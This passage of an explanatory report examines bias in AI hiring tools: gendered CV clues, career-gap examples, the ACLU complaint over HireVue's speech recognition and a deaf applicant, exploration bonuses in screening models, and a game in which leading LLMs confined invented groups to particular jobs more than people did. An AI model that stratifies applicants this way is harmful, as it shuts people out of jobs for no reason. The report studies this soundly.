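By the last row the CVs were useless for screening candidates. Parasurama and Sedoc found that they could bring the figure down to about 0.7 before a screening model lost accuracy. The true figure is probably higher, because they did not retrain the larger model after each removal, and a retrained model might have found new clues in the words that remained. But they judged the screening model by how well it predicted the firms' callbacks. If those callbacks favoured men, the model may have lost some accuracy because it was reproducing less of that bias.

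The terms that pointed to women included "ballet", "receptionist" and "wellesley", presumably for Wellesley, a women's college in Massachusetts. Those that pointed to men included "scout" and "forklift". Neither "executed" nor "captured" was among the 20 verbs most typical of men, so a list of suspect words from one employer may miss those that matter at another. Deleting "forklift" or "receptionist" would also remove information about work experience. Fabris and colleagues consider word deletion a weak remedy, because a CV reveals its author's sex in many places.

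Even if a model can detect an applicant's sex, that information affects the score only if it helps to predict the label. Whether it helps depends on who is in the training data and how accurate their labels are.

### A career gap in an unbalanced pool

The biographies show how much an unbalanced pool can matter even when the labels are accurate. De-Arteaga and colleagues took each person's occupation from the first sentence of the biography, so the labels didn't depend on a recruiter's opinion. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons. The bag-of-words model, with names and pronouns left in, recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. A recruiter who used it to search for surgeons would get a list that was 11.6% female. The model was generally worse at recognising people in occupations where their gender was underrepresented, though some of this may reflect men and women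 having different specialisms within an occupation.

In a smaller, invented example, an employer has records of 900 men and 100 women and knows for certain who succeeded in the job. Half the women and a tenth of the men have a career gap. The men with gaps do badly, perhaps because most had been dismissed from an earlier job, while the women with gaps do as well as anyone.

| | People | Succeeded | Success rate |
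|---|---|---|---|
| Men without a gap | 810 | 486 | 60% |
| Men with a gap | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Women without a gap | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Women with a gap | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The model's only input is whether a person has a gap. It estimates a 60% chance of success for people without one and 34% for people with one (48 of 140). The 34% is a correct average, but it is too high for the men and much too low for the women. It is closer to the men's rate because 90 of the 140 are men.

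With a cut-off of 50%, the model rejects everyone with a career gap, so it would reject Nadia, who spent three years at home. If new applicants resemble the old ones, it passes 90% of men and 50% of women, an impact ratio of 0.56. Of the women it rejects, 60% would have succeeded. This happens even though the labels are accurate and the model cannot distinguish men from women. The two conditions that Parasurama and Sedoc call necessary are therefore not necessary, unless "biased hiring data" is interpreted broadly enough to include an accurate record of an unbalanced workforce.

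Whether more data helps depends on whose data it is. Ten times as many people in the same proportions would give 480 successes among 1,400 people with gaps, which is still 34%. With 900 women instead of 100, there would be 288 successes among 540 people with gaps, or 53%, and everyone would pass. Everyone would already pass with 540 women, when the estimate reaches 50%.

An employer that cannot find 800 more women could count each of the 100 nine times, which also gives 53%. Fabris and colleagues describe a stricter version called balanced sampling, which evens out the groups separately among successes and failures. But copies add no new information, so the estimate for women with gaps would still rest on 50 people. If 27 of them had happened to succeed instead of 30, the model would again reject everyone with a gap. With a true success rate of 60%, 27 or fewer would succeed about one time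 in four. With records of 450 different women, a success rate that low would be very unlikely.

The larger sample does not make the scores for men with gaps more accurate. The model now gives them a 53% chance when their real chance is 20%, so it passes all 90, of whom 72 will fail. The scores are wrong because "has a gap" covers two different situations. Mujtaba and Mahapatra describe this problem as features without enough detail to classify a group accurately. Giving the model each applicant's sex would correct both estimates, but scoring people by sex is direct discrimination. The employer would do better to ask why the applicant stopped work, or to test what the applicant can do now.

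### The same pool with biased labels

Now suppose that women with gaps still do well 60% of the time, but the label comes from managers who rate only 20% of them as successful. Everything else stays the same.

| | Estimate for people with gaps, 100 women | Estimate with 900 women | Impact ratio with 100 women | Impact ratio with 900 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate labels | 34% | 53% | 0.56 | 1.00 |
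| Biased labels | 20% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.56 |

With 100 women, the impact ratio is 0.56 whether the labels are accurate or not. Adding more women raises the ratio only if their labels are accurate, because with biased labels the estimate stays at 20%.

If an employer added 800 women and its ratio stayed at 0.56, it still could not tell whether its managers were at fault, because a true success rate of 20% would produce the same records. It would need an independent measure of performance, such as sales figures or a work test marked without names. Outsiders do not know what label Amazon used, so they cannot tell whether a more balanced set of CVs would have removed the penalty on the word "women's".

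## The complaint against Intuit and HireVue: speech recognition and under-represented voices

In March 2025 the ACLU alleged that interview software had probably marked down a deaf woman because it could not transcribe her speech accurately. She had applied for a promotion at Intuit, which makes TurboTax. Intuit interviewed her on a platform run by HireVue, a large vendor of recorded interviews and hiring tests. Both companies deny the allegations, and HireVue says its AI did not assess her.

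### What the complaint alleges

The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) calls the applicant D.K. She is Pawnee, uses American Sign Language, and speaks English with a deaf accent. She had worked for Intuit seasonally since late 2019, first answering customers' tax questions and later supporting a team of about 400 people who did the same. According to the complaint, she earned a bonus every year, and her manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion to Seasonal Manager.

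In June 2024 Intuit asked D.K. to record an interview on HireVue's platform, which plays recorded questions and films the answers. She knew the platform did not subtitle everything, so she asked for a human captioner. The complaint says Intuit told her she could turn on subtitles in the software, but she found no such option when she started. She relied on the Chrome browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated words. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) cites several studies that found automatic captions do not give deaf readers full access to what people say.

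Intuit rejected her in August. In September she received an email advising her to give "more concise and direct answers" and to "practice active listening". The return address and generic wording led her to believe that HireVue's automated analysis had generated it.

The ACLU filed the complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC. It alleges that Intuit broke the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) by refusing a reasonable accommodation, and that both companies used a test that screens out deaf people. The ADA covers tests that screen out even one disabled person, so D.K. would not need to prove that deaf applicants as a group pass less often. The complaint also alleges that speech recognition works less well for Indigenous speakers of English, causing disparate impact by race under Title VII. That claim looks weaker because the complaint gives no selection rates by race,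 and the EEOC may not pursue it after the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on disparate impact. Colorado's anti-discrimination law covers both race and disability.

HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint rested on "an inaccurate assumption about the technology" and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit said that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right, a faulty transcript cannot have lowered D.K.'s score, and people at Intuit presumably judged the recording themselves. The captioning claim would still stand, because it concerns whether D.K. could follow the questions. The complaint contains no transcript or score that would show whether Friedman is right. D.K. asked for her personnel file in October 2024, but Intuit had given her very little of it by the time the complaint was filed.

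There is no sign of a decision yet. Creel and Rynarzewska's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers* mentions the complaint in mid-2026 but reports no outcome. Public Justice, one of the organisations representing her, doesn't report one on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, either.

### From audio to transcript to score

Whatever happened at Intuit, HireVue does sell automated scoring. Its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes how the scoring works. A speech recogniser from another company, Rev.ai, transcribes the recording. A language model then converts the text into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and a regression model turns those numbers into a score for one competency, such as adaptability or communication.

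The regression model learned from people's ratings of interview answers, not from past hiring decisions. HireVue trained about 60 raters to mark answers on a five-level scale, with two or three raters for each answer, and collected 99,411 ratings. The raters may have been biased, but a bad transcript can lower a score even if every rating was fair. As with the career gaps in a mostly male applicant pool, a model can misjudge a group that the data barely covers even when the labels are accurate. In this case the group is deaf speakers, who presumably contributed very little of the more than 50,000 hours of speech used to train Rev.ai's recogniser.

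Engineers measure a recogniser's mistakes by the word error rate (WER). They compare its transcript with a correct one and count the words it replaced (*S*), dropped (*D*) and added (*I*), then divide by the number of words the person actually said (*N*):

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Suppose Nadia says these ten words, "I calmed the customer down and then fixed her claim", and the recogniser writes, "I called the customer and then fixed her a claim". It has replaced "calmed" with "called", dropped "down" and added "a", so the WER is 3/10, or 30%.

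The WER counts these three errors equally, even though the extra "a" is harmless and the loss of "calmed" and "down" makes it seem that Nadia only telephoned the customer. A model that scores how she handles conflict now has much less evidence of that skill. If the correct transcript would have earned 3.4 out of 5 and this one earns 2.9, the errors cause her to be rejected at a cut-off of 3.

HireVue's method for explaining scores shows how this can happen. Its staff delete phrases from an answer and measure how much the score changes. In the adaptability model, "deal with challenges" was one of the phrases that affected the score. If a speech recogniser garbles that phrase, the effect is much the same as deleting it.

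In a more recent guide for employers, HireVue says its interview scoring does not consider accent or dialect because "scoring operates on text only". This is true of the scoring model alone, but the text contains the speech recogniser's mistakes, and a speaker's accent affects how many there are.

### Whose speech the software gets wrong

The complaint cites Koenecke and colleagues' *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020) as evidence that commercial recognisers did significantly worse on Black speakers than on white speakers. Those systems are now old, and recent results are less uniform. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) analysed Fair-Speech, a collection of recordings by people in the United States. Error rates were far higher for men than for women. They were significantly lower than average for several groups of non-native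 speakers and very slightly higher than average for native speakers. However, the Fair-Speech speakers read prompted sentences, according to *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), whereas interview applicants have to improvise.

HireVue's tests found that the software made more errors with non-native speakers. Sheard (2025), in *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, quotes the company's 2022 figures, which put the WER below 10% on average for English speakers in the United States, but at 12% to 22% for non-native speakers, depending on their country of origin. The software got roughly one word in five wrong for people from China, who had the 22% rate. HireVue defended its choice of recogniser by pointing out that a competing service had a WER as high as 45% for the same group. In its 2025 statement, HireVue reports a WER of 7% to 10% for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. For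 non-native speakers, it says only that Rev.ai again made fewer errors than its competitors.

Sheard, a legal scholar in Melbourne, interviewed 23 people about hiring software in Australia, 18 of them recruiters. Two had asked their vendor whether its system put candidates with accents at a disadvantage. The vendors reassured them, one saying that the software was "really good at understanding accents", but produced no evidence. The lack of evidence matters in Australia because only 6% of the applicants in HireVue's 2022 scoring data came from Australia or New Zealand, compared with 78% from North America. Sheard's interviews show how little recruiters knew about the systems they had bought, but not how often candidates lost jobs because of an accent, and several of the harms her interviewees described were hypothetical.

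The gaps for deaf speakers seem to be much larger. The complaint cites Zhao and colleagues (2024), who tested several recognisers and found that they performed ten times worse on deaf and hard-of-hearing people, getting every other word wrong on average. That would mean a WER of around 50%, compared with about 5% for hearing people. The complaint gives no figure for Rev.ai.

Speech disabilities can also change the type of error that speech recognisers make. *Improving ASR Fairness for Cleft Lip and Palate Speech* (2025) found that recognisers mostly replaced words in typical speech, but mostly added words when the speaker had a cleft lip or palate. An applicant with a cleft palate could therefore be scored partly on words they did not say.

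### Whether the errors reach the score

Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, tested whether bias in speech recognition carries through to interview scores. Their results are the best evidence against the ACLU's argument. They took two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people, and transcribed each interview by hand and with four recognisers. They trained scoring models on the different transcripts. The commercial recognisers were significantly biased in nearly all the comparisons, which covered second-language speakers, people of colour, and men and women, but this did not lead to meaningful bias in the interview scores.

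One likely reason is that people repeat themselves. Nadia's answer might contain three words, any one of which is enough for the model to rate her as able to handle conflict. If the recogniser gets each word wrong independently, the chance that it gets all three wrong is 0.1% at a WER of 10% and 0.8% at 20%, so doubling the error rate makes little difference. At 50%, the chance is 12.5%. Real errors tend to come in clusters, which would make all three figures higher.

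Hickman and colleagues did not compare deaf and hearing people, so their reassuring result covers the moderate gaps but not the largest one. It still weakens any claim that a higher WER automatically means a lower score. The complaint's argument on race depends partly on a link between WER and scores, as do the worries about accents among Sheard's recruiters.

### Why an employer would not notice

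HireVue (2025) advertises "near-human accuracy on a variety of accents and dialects". That claim can be true on average even if the software fails a small group almost completely. If 990 of 1,000 applicants have a word error rate of 8% and ten deaf applicants have a rate of 50%, the average is 8.4%. Even if the software got every word from those ten wrong, the average would still be below 9%. Choosing the recogniser with the best average does not solve this. *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (2025), which ranks recognisers on both accuracy and fairness, found that a slight gain in accuracy can come with a larger loss of fairness.

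Researchers face the same difficulty with small groups. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* compares only groups with at least 50 recordings, and *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* found that some groups in Fair-Speech had too few speakers to measure. Excluding small groups is a sensible precaution against noise, but it leaves the least-represented speakers out of the results.

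A transcription error is also hard to spot without a record of what the person said. According to the complaint, Intuit had earlier used software to measure how closely D.K. followed a script on customer calls, and it wrongly reported that she was departing from the script. She and her manager could work out that the cause was transcription errors because they knew what she was supposed to say. Intuit then moved her from phone calls to text chat. An interview has no script to check against, and applicants normally see a feedback report at most, not the transcript. HireVue recommends letting candidates re-record their answers, but candidates cannot tell which answers the software transcribed incorrectly.

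If HireVue's software detects too little content in an answer, it passes the answer to a human reviewer. This safeguard would catch a nearly empty transcript, but not a full one with the wrong words.

Checks on selection rates are unlikely to reveal the problem either, because employers rarely know which applicants are disabled. The ADA generally forbids them to ask before making a job offer, and Sheard notes that their data on disabled employees tends to be sparse and of low quality. HireVue checks its models for differences by gender, age and race, and its training method directly penalises such differences, but the method cannot penalise a gap for a group that nobody has recorded. The racial categories are also incomplete, because the white, Hispanic, Black and Asian applicants in HireVue's latest published sample add up to 100%, which leaves no share for Indigenous people such as D.K.

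Missing records can hide other kinds of disability discrimination too. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) filed a complaint in California against another vendor, Criteria Corporation, over a test that asks applicants to match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU says the test closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism. An employer that does not know which applicants are autistic cannot tell whether they fail it more often than others.

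### The vendors' case

HireVue argues that its software should be compared with ordinary interviews. Human interviewers have their own preferences and may judge the same answer differently at different times of day. HireVue asks everyone the same questions and scores their answers in the same way. The experiments with fictitious CVs support the premise that people discriminate when they assess candidates unaided.

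Some evidence also supports the conclusion. *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Koenig et al., 2023) presents six projects in real organisations and finds that software scored candidates' answers as accurately and reliably as human judges, with little or no adverse impact. HireVue hosts the paper on its website, and reports an average correlation of 0.69 between its scores and its raters' scores. Squaring that figure gives 0.48, so the two sets of scores share about half of their variation. Like the 95% agreement at St George's, the correlation does not show which candidates the software and the raters disagree about.

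In a much larger test, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Interviews led by the AI produced 12% more job offers. But human recruiters evaluated the interviews in all three groups, so the experiment supports using AI to conduct interviews but not to score them.

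Employers can ask everyone the same questions and have trained people mark the answers on a fixed scale, without using AI to score them. HireVue says this is what happens when a candidate opts out of AI scoring. A human marker may also struggle with a deaf accent, or be prejudiced against it, but can at least notice the difficulty and ask for an interpreter. Applicants may be reluctant to opt out if they fear that the employer will hold it against them. According to the complaint, D.K. thought that asking Intuit to waive the HireVue interview would hurt her chances, so she did not ask.

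Consistency can also work against an applicant, as it did at St George's. An AI developer told Sheard that some members of a group get past biased human recruiters, but that software with the same bias might shut out all of them. That claim is too strong for speech recognition, because its errors vary from speaker to speaker. But HireVue has more than 1,100 customers, so a person whose speech its recogniser transcribes badly may face the same recogniser at several employers.

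HireVue could find out how serious this is by repeating Hickman and colleagues' comparison on recorded answers from deaf volunteers. People who understand the volunteers' speech would write correct transcripts, and HireVue would score both these and the automatic ones. Any drop in score from the correct transcript to the automatic one would be due to the recogniser.

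## A Fortune 500 screening experiment: learning only from the people selected

A hiring model can become biased after an employer starts using it, even if every label it learned from was correct. The cause is selective feedback. The employer sees results only for the people it selects, so its records don't show which rejections were wrong.

Suppose an employer recruits from two groups, A and B, and half the people in each would succeed in the job. The employer has hired from group A for years and knows its success rate is 50%. It then hires three people from group B, and all three fail, which happens by chance one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). A model that scores applicants by their group's past success rate now gives group B a score of 0% and stops selecting its members. The employer hires no one else from group B, so the score never changes.

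The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the first three people from group B all succeed, which is as likely as all three failing, the model overestimates the group's success rate at 100% and the employer hires more of its members. About half of them fail, and the estimate falls towards 50%. If 800 employers each tried three people from group B, about 100 would shut the group out permanently, while another 100 would overrate it only briefly. On average, group B loses out, although no employer is prejudiced and the two groups are equally able.

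Dropping group B only after three failures is also fairly lenient. A model that always picks from the group with the better record would drop it after one success in three too, since 33% is below 50%. The chance of at most one success in three is one half, so about 400 of the 800 employers would stop hiring from group B.

An employer that tested its model against its own records would find no error, because the model predicts that people from group B will fail and all three in its records did. Hiring another thousand people from group A would provide no information about group B. The model itself keeps the data on group B scarce, whereas the shortage of women in Amazon's data existed before the company built its models.

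### A bonus for uncertainty

This is an example of a bandit problem, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. A gambler with several machines can keep playing the one that has paid best so far (exploitation) or try a less familiar one to learn whether it pays better (exploration). Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied this idea to CV screening. As far as they could establish, most commercial hiring models only exploit. They built one that also explores, by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's score:

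score = predicted chance of success + 1.96 × uncertainty

The weight of 1.96 comes from the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval. The score is the upper end of that interval, so it reflects how good an applicant could plausibly be.

Uncertainty is higher for applicants who differ from the people in the training data. If the model used only one yes-or-no feature, such as a career gap, the formula of Li and colleagues would reduce to:

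uncertainty = |*x* − *p*| / √(*n p* (1 − *p*))

Here *x* is 1 for an applicant with a gap and 0 for one without, *n* is the number of people in the training data, and *p* is the share of them with a gap. For a rare feature, the uncertainty about an applicant who has it is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of people in the training data who had it.

Suppose Nadia's insurer has interviewed 2,500 people, of whom 100 had a career gap. It hired 20% of those without a gap and 10% of those with one. Nadia, who has a gap, is competing with Daniel, who doesn't have one. The table shows their scores now and after the insurer has interviewed 300 more people with gaps and hired 10% of them.

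| | Predicted chance | Uncertainty | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel, now | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.208 |
| Nadia, now | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.192 | 0.292 |
| Daniel, after 300 more interviews | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.215 |
| Nadia, after 300 more interviews | 0.10 | 0.046 | 0.091 | 0.191 |

A model that only exploits ranks Daniel first both times. The exploring model ranks Nadia first at the start, because the insurer has little evidence about people with gaps. By the end, the additional evidence has halved Nadia's bonus, and Daniel ranks first. If the insurer had instead hired 75 of the 300, the predicted chance for people with gaps would have risen to 21% (85 of 400), and Nadia would have ranked above Daniel on prediction alone.

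The bonus therefore differs from a quota, which stays in force whatever the employer learns. It also does not depend only on race or sex, so an applicant from a majority group with an unusual degree or work history can receive a large bonus.

### The firm and the two models

Li and colleagues obtained 88,666 applications to an unnamed Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The applications date from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters decided whom to interview without meeting the applicants, and rejected about 95% of them. The firm hired about one in ten of those it interviewed. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires.

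The researchers compared two models with the recruiters. They trained both on the 2,617 people the firm had interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict whether the firm would hire an applicant if it interviewed them. One was a standard supervised-learning model, which selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added the uncertainty bonus to this prediction. Each model then selected as many people as the recruiters had from the 39,947 who applied from January 2018 onwards. After every 100 applicants, the researchers retrained each model on the results of its own choices.

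Many employers train a model once and never update it. Li and colleagues did not test a fixed model like this. Their supervised model learned from its selections, so it is a better version of conventional screening than many employers use.

### Estimating results for people the firm never interviewed

Selective feedback was a problem for the researchers too. Applicants had reported their race and sex, so the researchers knew these for the people each model selected. But the recruiters had rejected many of these people, so there was no record of whether the firm would have hired them. Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways.

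The simplest comparison used only people the firm had interviewed. The researchers ranked them by each model's score and by the score of another model that imitated the recruiters. The firm had hired 16.7% of the people whom the supervised model ranked in the top half but the imitation model did not, and 7.5% of those whom the imitation model ranked there but the supervised model did not. The exploring model beat the imitation model by a similar margin.

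To estimate hires among everyone the models selected, the researchers gave more weight to interviewed applicants who had been unlikely to get an interview. Suppose a model selects 100 applicants. Recruiters usually interview 20% of people with backgrounds like those of the first 60, so 12 got interviews, and the firm hired 3. Recruiters usually interview 5% of people like the other 40, so 2 got interviews, and the firm hired 1. Each hire from the first group counts as five (1 / 0.20), and the hire from the second counts as 20 (1 / 0.05), so the estimate is 3 × 5 + 1 × 20 = 35 hires per 100 selected applicants. If the firm had turned down that one person from the second group, the estimate would be 15. The real calculation used far more people, but it also depended heavily on applicants whom recruiters had interviewed against their usual preferences.

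This method assumes that the recruiters did not notice anything important that was missing from the data. If they had rejected the weaker of two applicants who looked identical in the data, the estimates for the models would be too high. The researchers could check this because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot quality that the data missed, the people chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, but they did no better.

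The random assignment also identified borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. Of these applicants, the firm hired 8.5% of those the supervised model scored high and 5.6% of those it scored low. For the exploring model, the figures were 8.5% and 6.3%. Judging by the standard errors, either difference could be due to chance, so this is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence that the models chose better than the recruiters.

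### More hires, and fewer or more Black and Hispanic interviewees

The first row of this table comes from the weighting method. The other two are direct counts.

| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewees hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Female interviewees | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Both models would have roughly tripled the share of interviews that led to a hire. The supervised model would have cut the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half, while the exploring model would have more than doubled it. Both models would have given women a larger share of interviews than the recruiters did, so supervised learning does not reduce every disadvantaged group's share.

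Black and Hispanic applicants were about 13% of the pool, so the shares can be converted into approximate impact ratios. Compared with everyone else, their ratio was about 0.7 with the recruiters and 0.3 with the supervised model. With the exploring model, they had the higher selection rate, and the ratio for White and Asian applicants was about 0.5. All three results fail the four-fifths rule, but in the third, White and Asian applicants had the lower selection rate.

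The exploring model would face another legal objection because its inputs included race, ethnicity and gender, so Li and colleagues ran it again without them. Black and Hispanic applicants received 14% of the interviews, close to their share of the pool, and the hiring rate fell modestly. Asian applicants rose from 43% to 63% of interviewees, and White applicants fell from 33% to 23%. The original model had given Asian applicants smaller bonuses because being Asian was common in the data. Without that input, the model gave them larger bonuses because their degrees and jobs were less common.

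The researchers also tried requiring the supervised model to select each group in proportion to its share of applicants. The estimated hiring rate dropped to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. They attribute the drop to applying the rule to batches of 100 applicants, which meant selecting about one Black or Hispanic person from each batch, whether it contained several strong candidates or none.

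### What the hiring rates leave open

The exploring model's 27% is an average over all its selections, so we cannot tell from it how often the firm would have hired the Black and Hispanic applicants among them. Suppose the firm would have hired 32% of the White and Asian applicants the model selected, the same rate as for the supervised model. For the overall rate to be 27%, it would then have hired only 11% of the Black and Hispanic applicants selected, about the same rate as the recruiters achieved. Li and colleagues point out that the model did not select fewer Black and Hispanic applicants as results came in, and infer that these applicants were doing well enough. But they say that neither model showed signs of learning over the 16 months, which makes the steady share harder to interpret.

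One reason for the lack of learning is that the researchers could add the result for an applicant the model selected only if a recruiter had also interviewed that applicant. They give the example of a model that selects 50 theatre graduates when the firm interviewed only five. In real use, the model would learn from all 50.

To show what learning might look like, the researchers ran a simulation in which the Black applicants in their data became steadily stronger during 2018, until the firm would have hired every one of them. The exploring model soon began selecting more Black applicants. The supervised model eventually did too, but much more slowly, because it had been selecting so few. Unlike the model in the example of groups A and B, it did not shut the group out permanently, because it evaluated applicants on many features and still selected an occasional Black applicant. A fixed model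 would not have adapted to the change.

Selective feedback may not be the only reason for the supervised model's low figure of 4.2%. Black and Hispanic people made up over 9% of interviewees but under 5% of hires, so the firm hired them at roughly half the rate of others after an interview. A model trained on these results would probably rank them lower even with thousands of examples. The difference in hiring rates could reflect their qualifications, or it could be label bias, because hiring is a human judgement. The firm's interviewers graded candidates on criteria that included "cultural fit", and then voted. If they undervalued Black candidates, both models learned to predict that, and a higher hiring rate means only that the models better predicted the interviewers' decisions.

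Job performance would be a better test, but few records of it existed. Among 180 hired workers with performance ratings, those the recruiters were most likely to pick were less likely to get the top rating. The two models' scores had mostly weak positive links with ratings and promotions. Li and colleagues warn that such a small group may be unrepresentative, and managers' ratings can be biased too.

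### Language models in a hiring game

An LLM can make a similar mistake within one conversation, without any retraining. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of a city whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a job comes up and one person from each group applies. The player picks an applicant, learns whether that person was a good fit, and earns a point if so.

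The jobs fall into four classes, represented by lawyers, doctors, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, so group membership does not predict success, but players do not know this. Players whose Tufa doctor succeeds tend to choose a Tufa the next time they need a doctor.

Early success is probably a more common cause of the effect than failure, because only one hire in ten fails. A player who is satisfied with Tufa doctors has no reason to find out whether the other groups would do as well. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) attributes the effect to failure, which can also play a role, since a player whose Tufa doctor does badly is unlikely to hire another.

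Wu and colleagues measured how far each group became confined to particular jobs. Their stratification index uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares of a group's jobs in the four classes, its entropy is:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + *p*₃ log₂ *p*₃ + *p*₄ log₂ *p*₄)

A class with none of a group's jobs adds nothing to that group's entropy. Entropy is 2 when a group's jobs are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 when they are all in one class. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the four groups, averaged over all the games played, so it runs from 0 (no stratification) to 2 (complete stratification). If every group got 70% of its jobs in one class, 20% in a second and 10% in a third, the entropy would be 1.16 and the index 0.84. If every group's jobs were split 85% and 15% between two classes, the index would be 1.39.

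| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before answering | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading LLMs tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely split evenly into four classes. People scored much higher than random assignment, and the leading LLMs averaged 65% higher than people. Within each model family, newer and larger models stratified more. Claude Sonnet 4's index was over eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, reported in July 2026 that tests of more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the same trend.

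The LLMs might simply have associated certain names with certain jobs. To check, Wu and colleagues measured how much each group's jobs changed from one game to the next, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. The LLMs averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, which suggests that chance results early in each game usually decided who got which jobs. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.30 when it answered directly. Because it stratified so strongly but assigned similar jobs each time, it may have been reacting partly to the names or to their order in the prompt.

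### How far the game resembles hiring

Every applicant in this game is equally likely to succeed, so a player who only wants points has no reason to try a different group. Choosing the same group again harms the applicants, who are confined to certain jobs for no reason. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, so that players kept failing and had more reason to try other groups, most of the LLMs stratified less. When success rates varied by job, based on GPT-4o's own estimates, GPT-4o's index was 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first.

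In another version, the groups did differ. Each was best at one class of job, with a 90% success rate, and worst at another, with 75%. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds made no difference. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the influence of early results, but the task was also very hard. A player who tested every group equally over 80 rounds would see each one only five times in each class of job. A group with a 75% success rate succeeds all five times about one time in four, so even a careful player would often choose wrongly.

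Real screening differs from the game in other ways. An LLM that judges one CV per prompt, as in the study by Gao, Jiang and Yan, gets no data on what happened to the people it chose. The game is closer to an AI agent that keeps a record of past hires and their results, though such an agent would wait months for each result and have information about applicants far beyond their ethnic group.

Extra information reduced the effect in a version of the game about placing refugees in cities. Adding the refugees' age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average. Adding their hair colour and the shape of their tattoos lowered it by 0.42, even though these details have little to do with settling in a city. Asking the LLMs to reason before answering helped only slightly in the original game, and raising the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, barely helped.

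A diversity bonus worked best. Wu and colleagues told the LLMs that the mayor would pay extra for variety. Each hire earned a bonus of 1/(1 + *k*) points, where *k* is the number of earlier hires from the same group for the same class of job, so the first Tufa in a class earned 1 point and the fourth earned 0.25. Almost all the LLMs then stratified less than random assignment would, though Gemini remained biased. Telling them to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, was much less effective.

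Like the uncertainty bonus of Li and colleagues, this bonus shrinks as a group becomes more familiar, but it rewards variety for its own sake. It would keep favouring a less-hired group even after the player had good evidence that the group did worse, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it could then reduce the number of successful hires. An employer that based such a bonus on ethnic group would also be treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

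### Confirmation bias or too little exploration

Wu and colleagues say the LLMs explored too little. Whether this is also confirmation bias depends on how a decision-maker would treat evidence against its belief. A manager who explains away a good score has the evidence but disregards it. The model that rejects group B counts every result correctly but never receives the ones that would change its estimate. If the employer hired ten people from group B anyway and five succeeded, the model would raise its estimate. The supervised model in the simulation likewise changed its selections once its data included enough successful Black applicants, so "too little exploration" describes it more accurately than "confirmation bias".

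The LLM game does not show whether LLMs discount evidence. They chose differently when a diversity bonus rewarded them for it, but they would probably have done so whether or not they were discounting evidence. A better test would be to show an LLM a run of successes by a group it had been avoiding, without offering any bonus, and see whether its choices change.

According to Li and colleagues, some developers of hiring models label every applicant whom the employer did not interview as a failure. This common practice is much closer to confirmation bias, because each rejection becomes evidence for the next one. Suppose the employer in the first example does this and then rejects 50 more people from group B. Its records now contain 53 failures and no successes, although it has tried only three people. An uncertainty bonus would not help much, because it shrinks as the number of records grows,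 and the model would count the 50 untested people as if their performance were known.

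## The University of Washington experiment: reviewers who follow a biased recommendation

Employers often defend hiring software by pointing out that a person reviews its recommendations. In a survey cited by the University of Washington, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they never rejected an applicant without human review. Human review protects applicants from biased advice only if reviewers notice it and overrule it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people were given racially biased recommendations and mostly followed them.

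### Five CVs, four minutes, three choices

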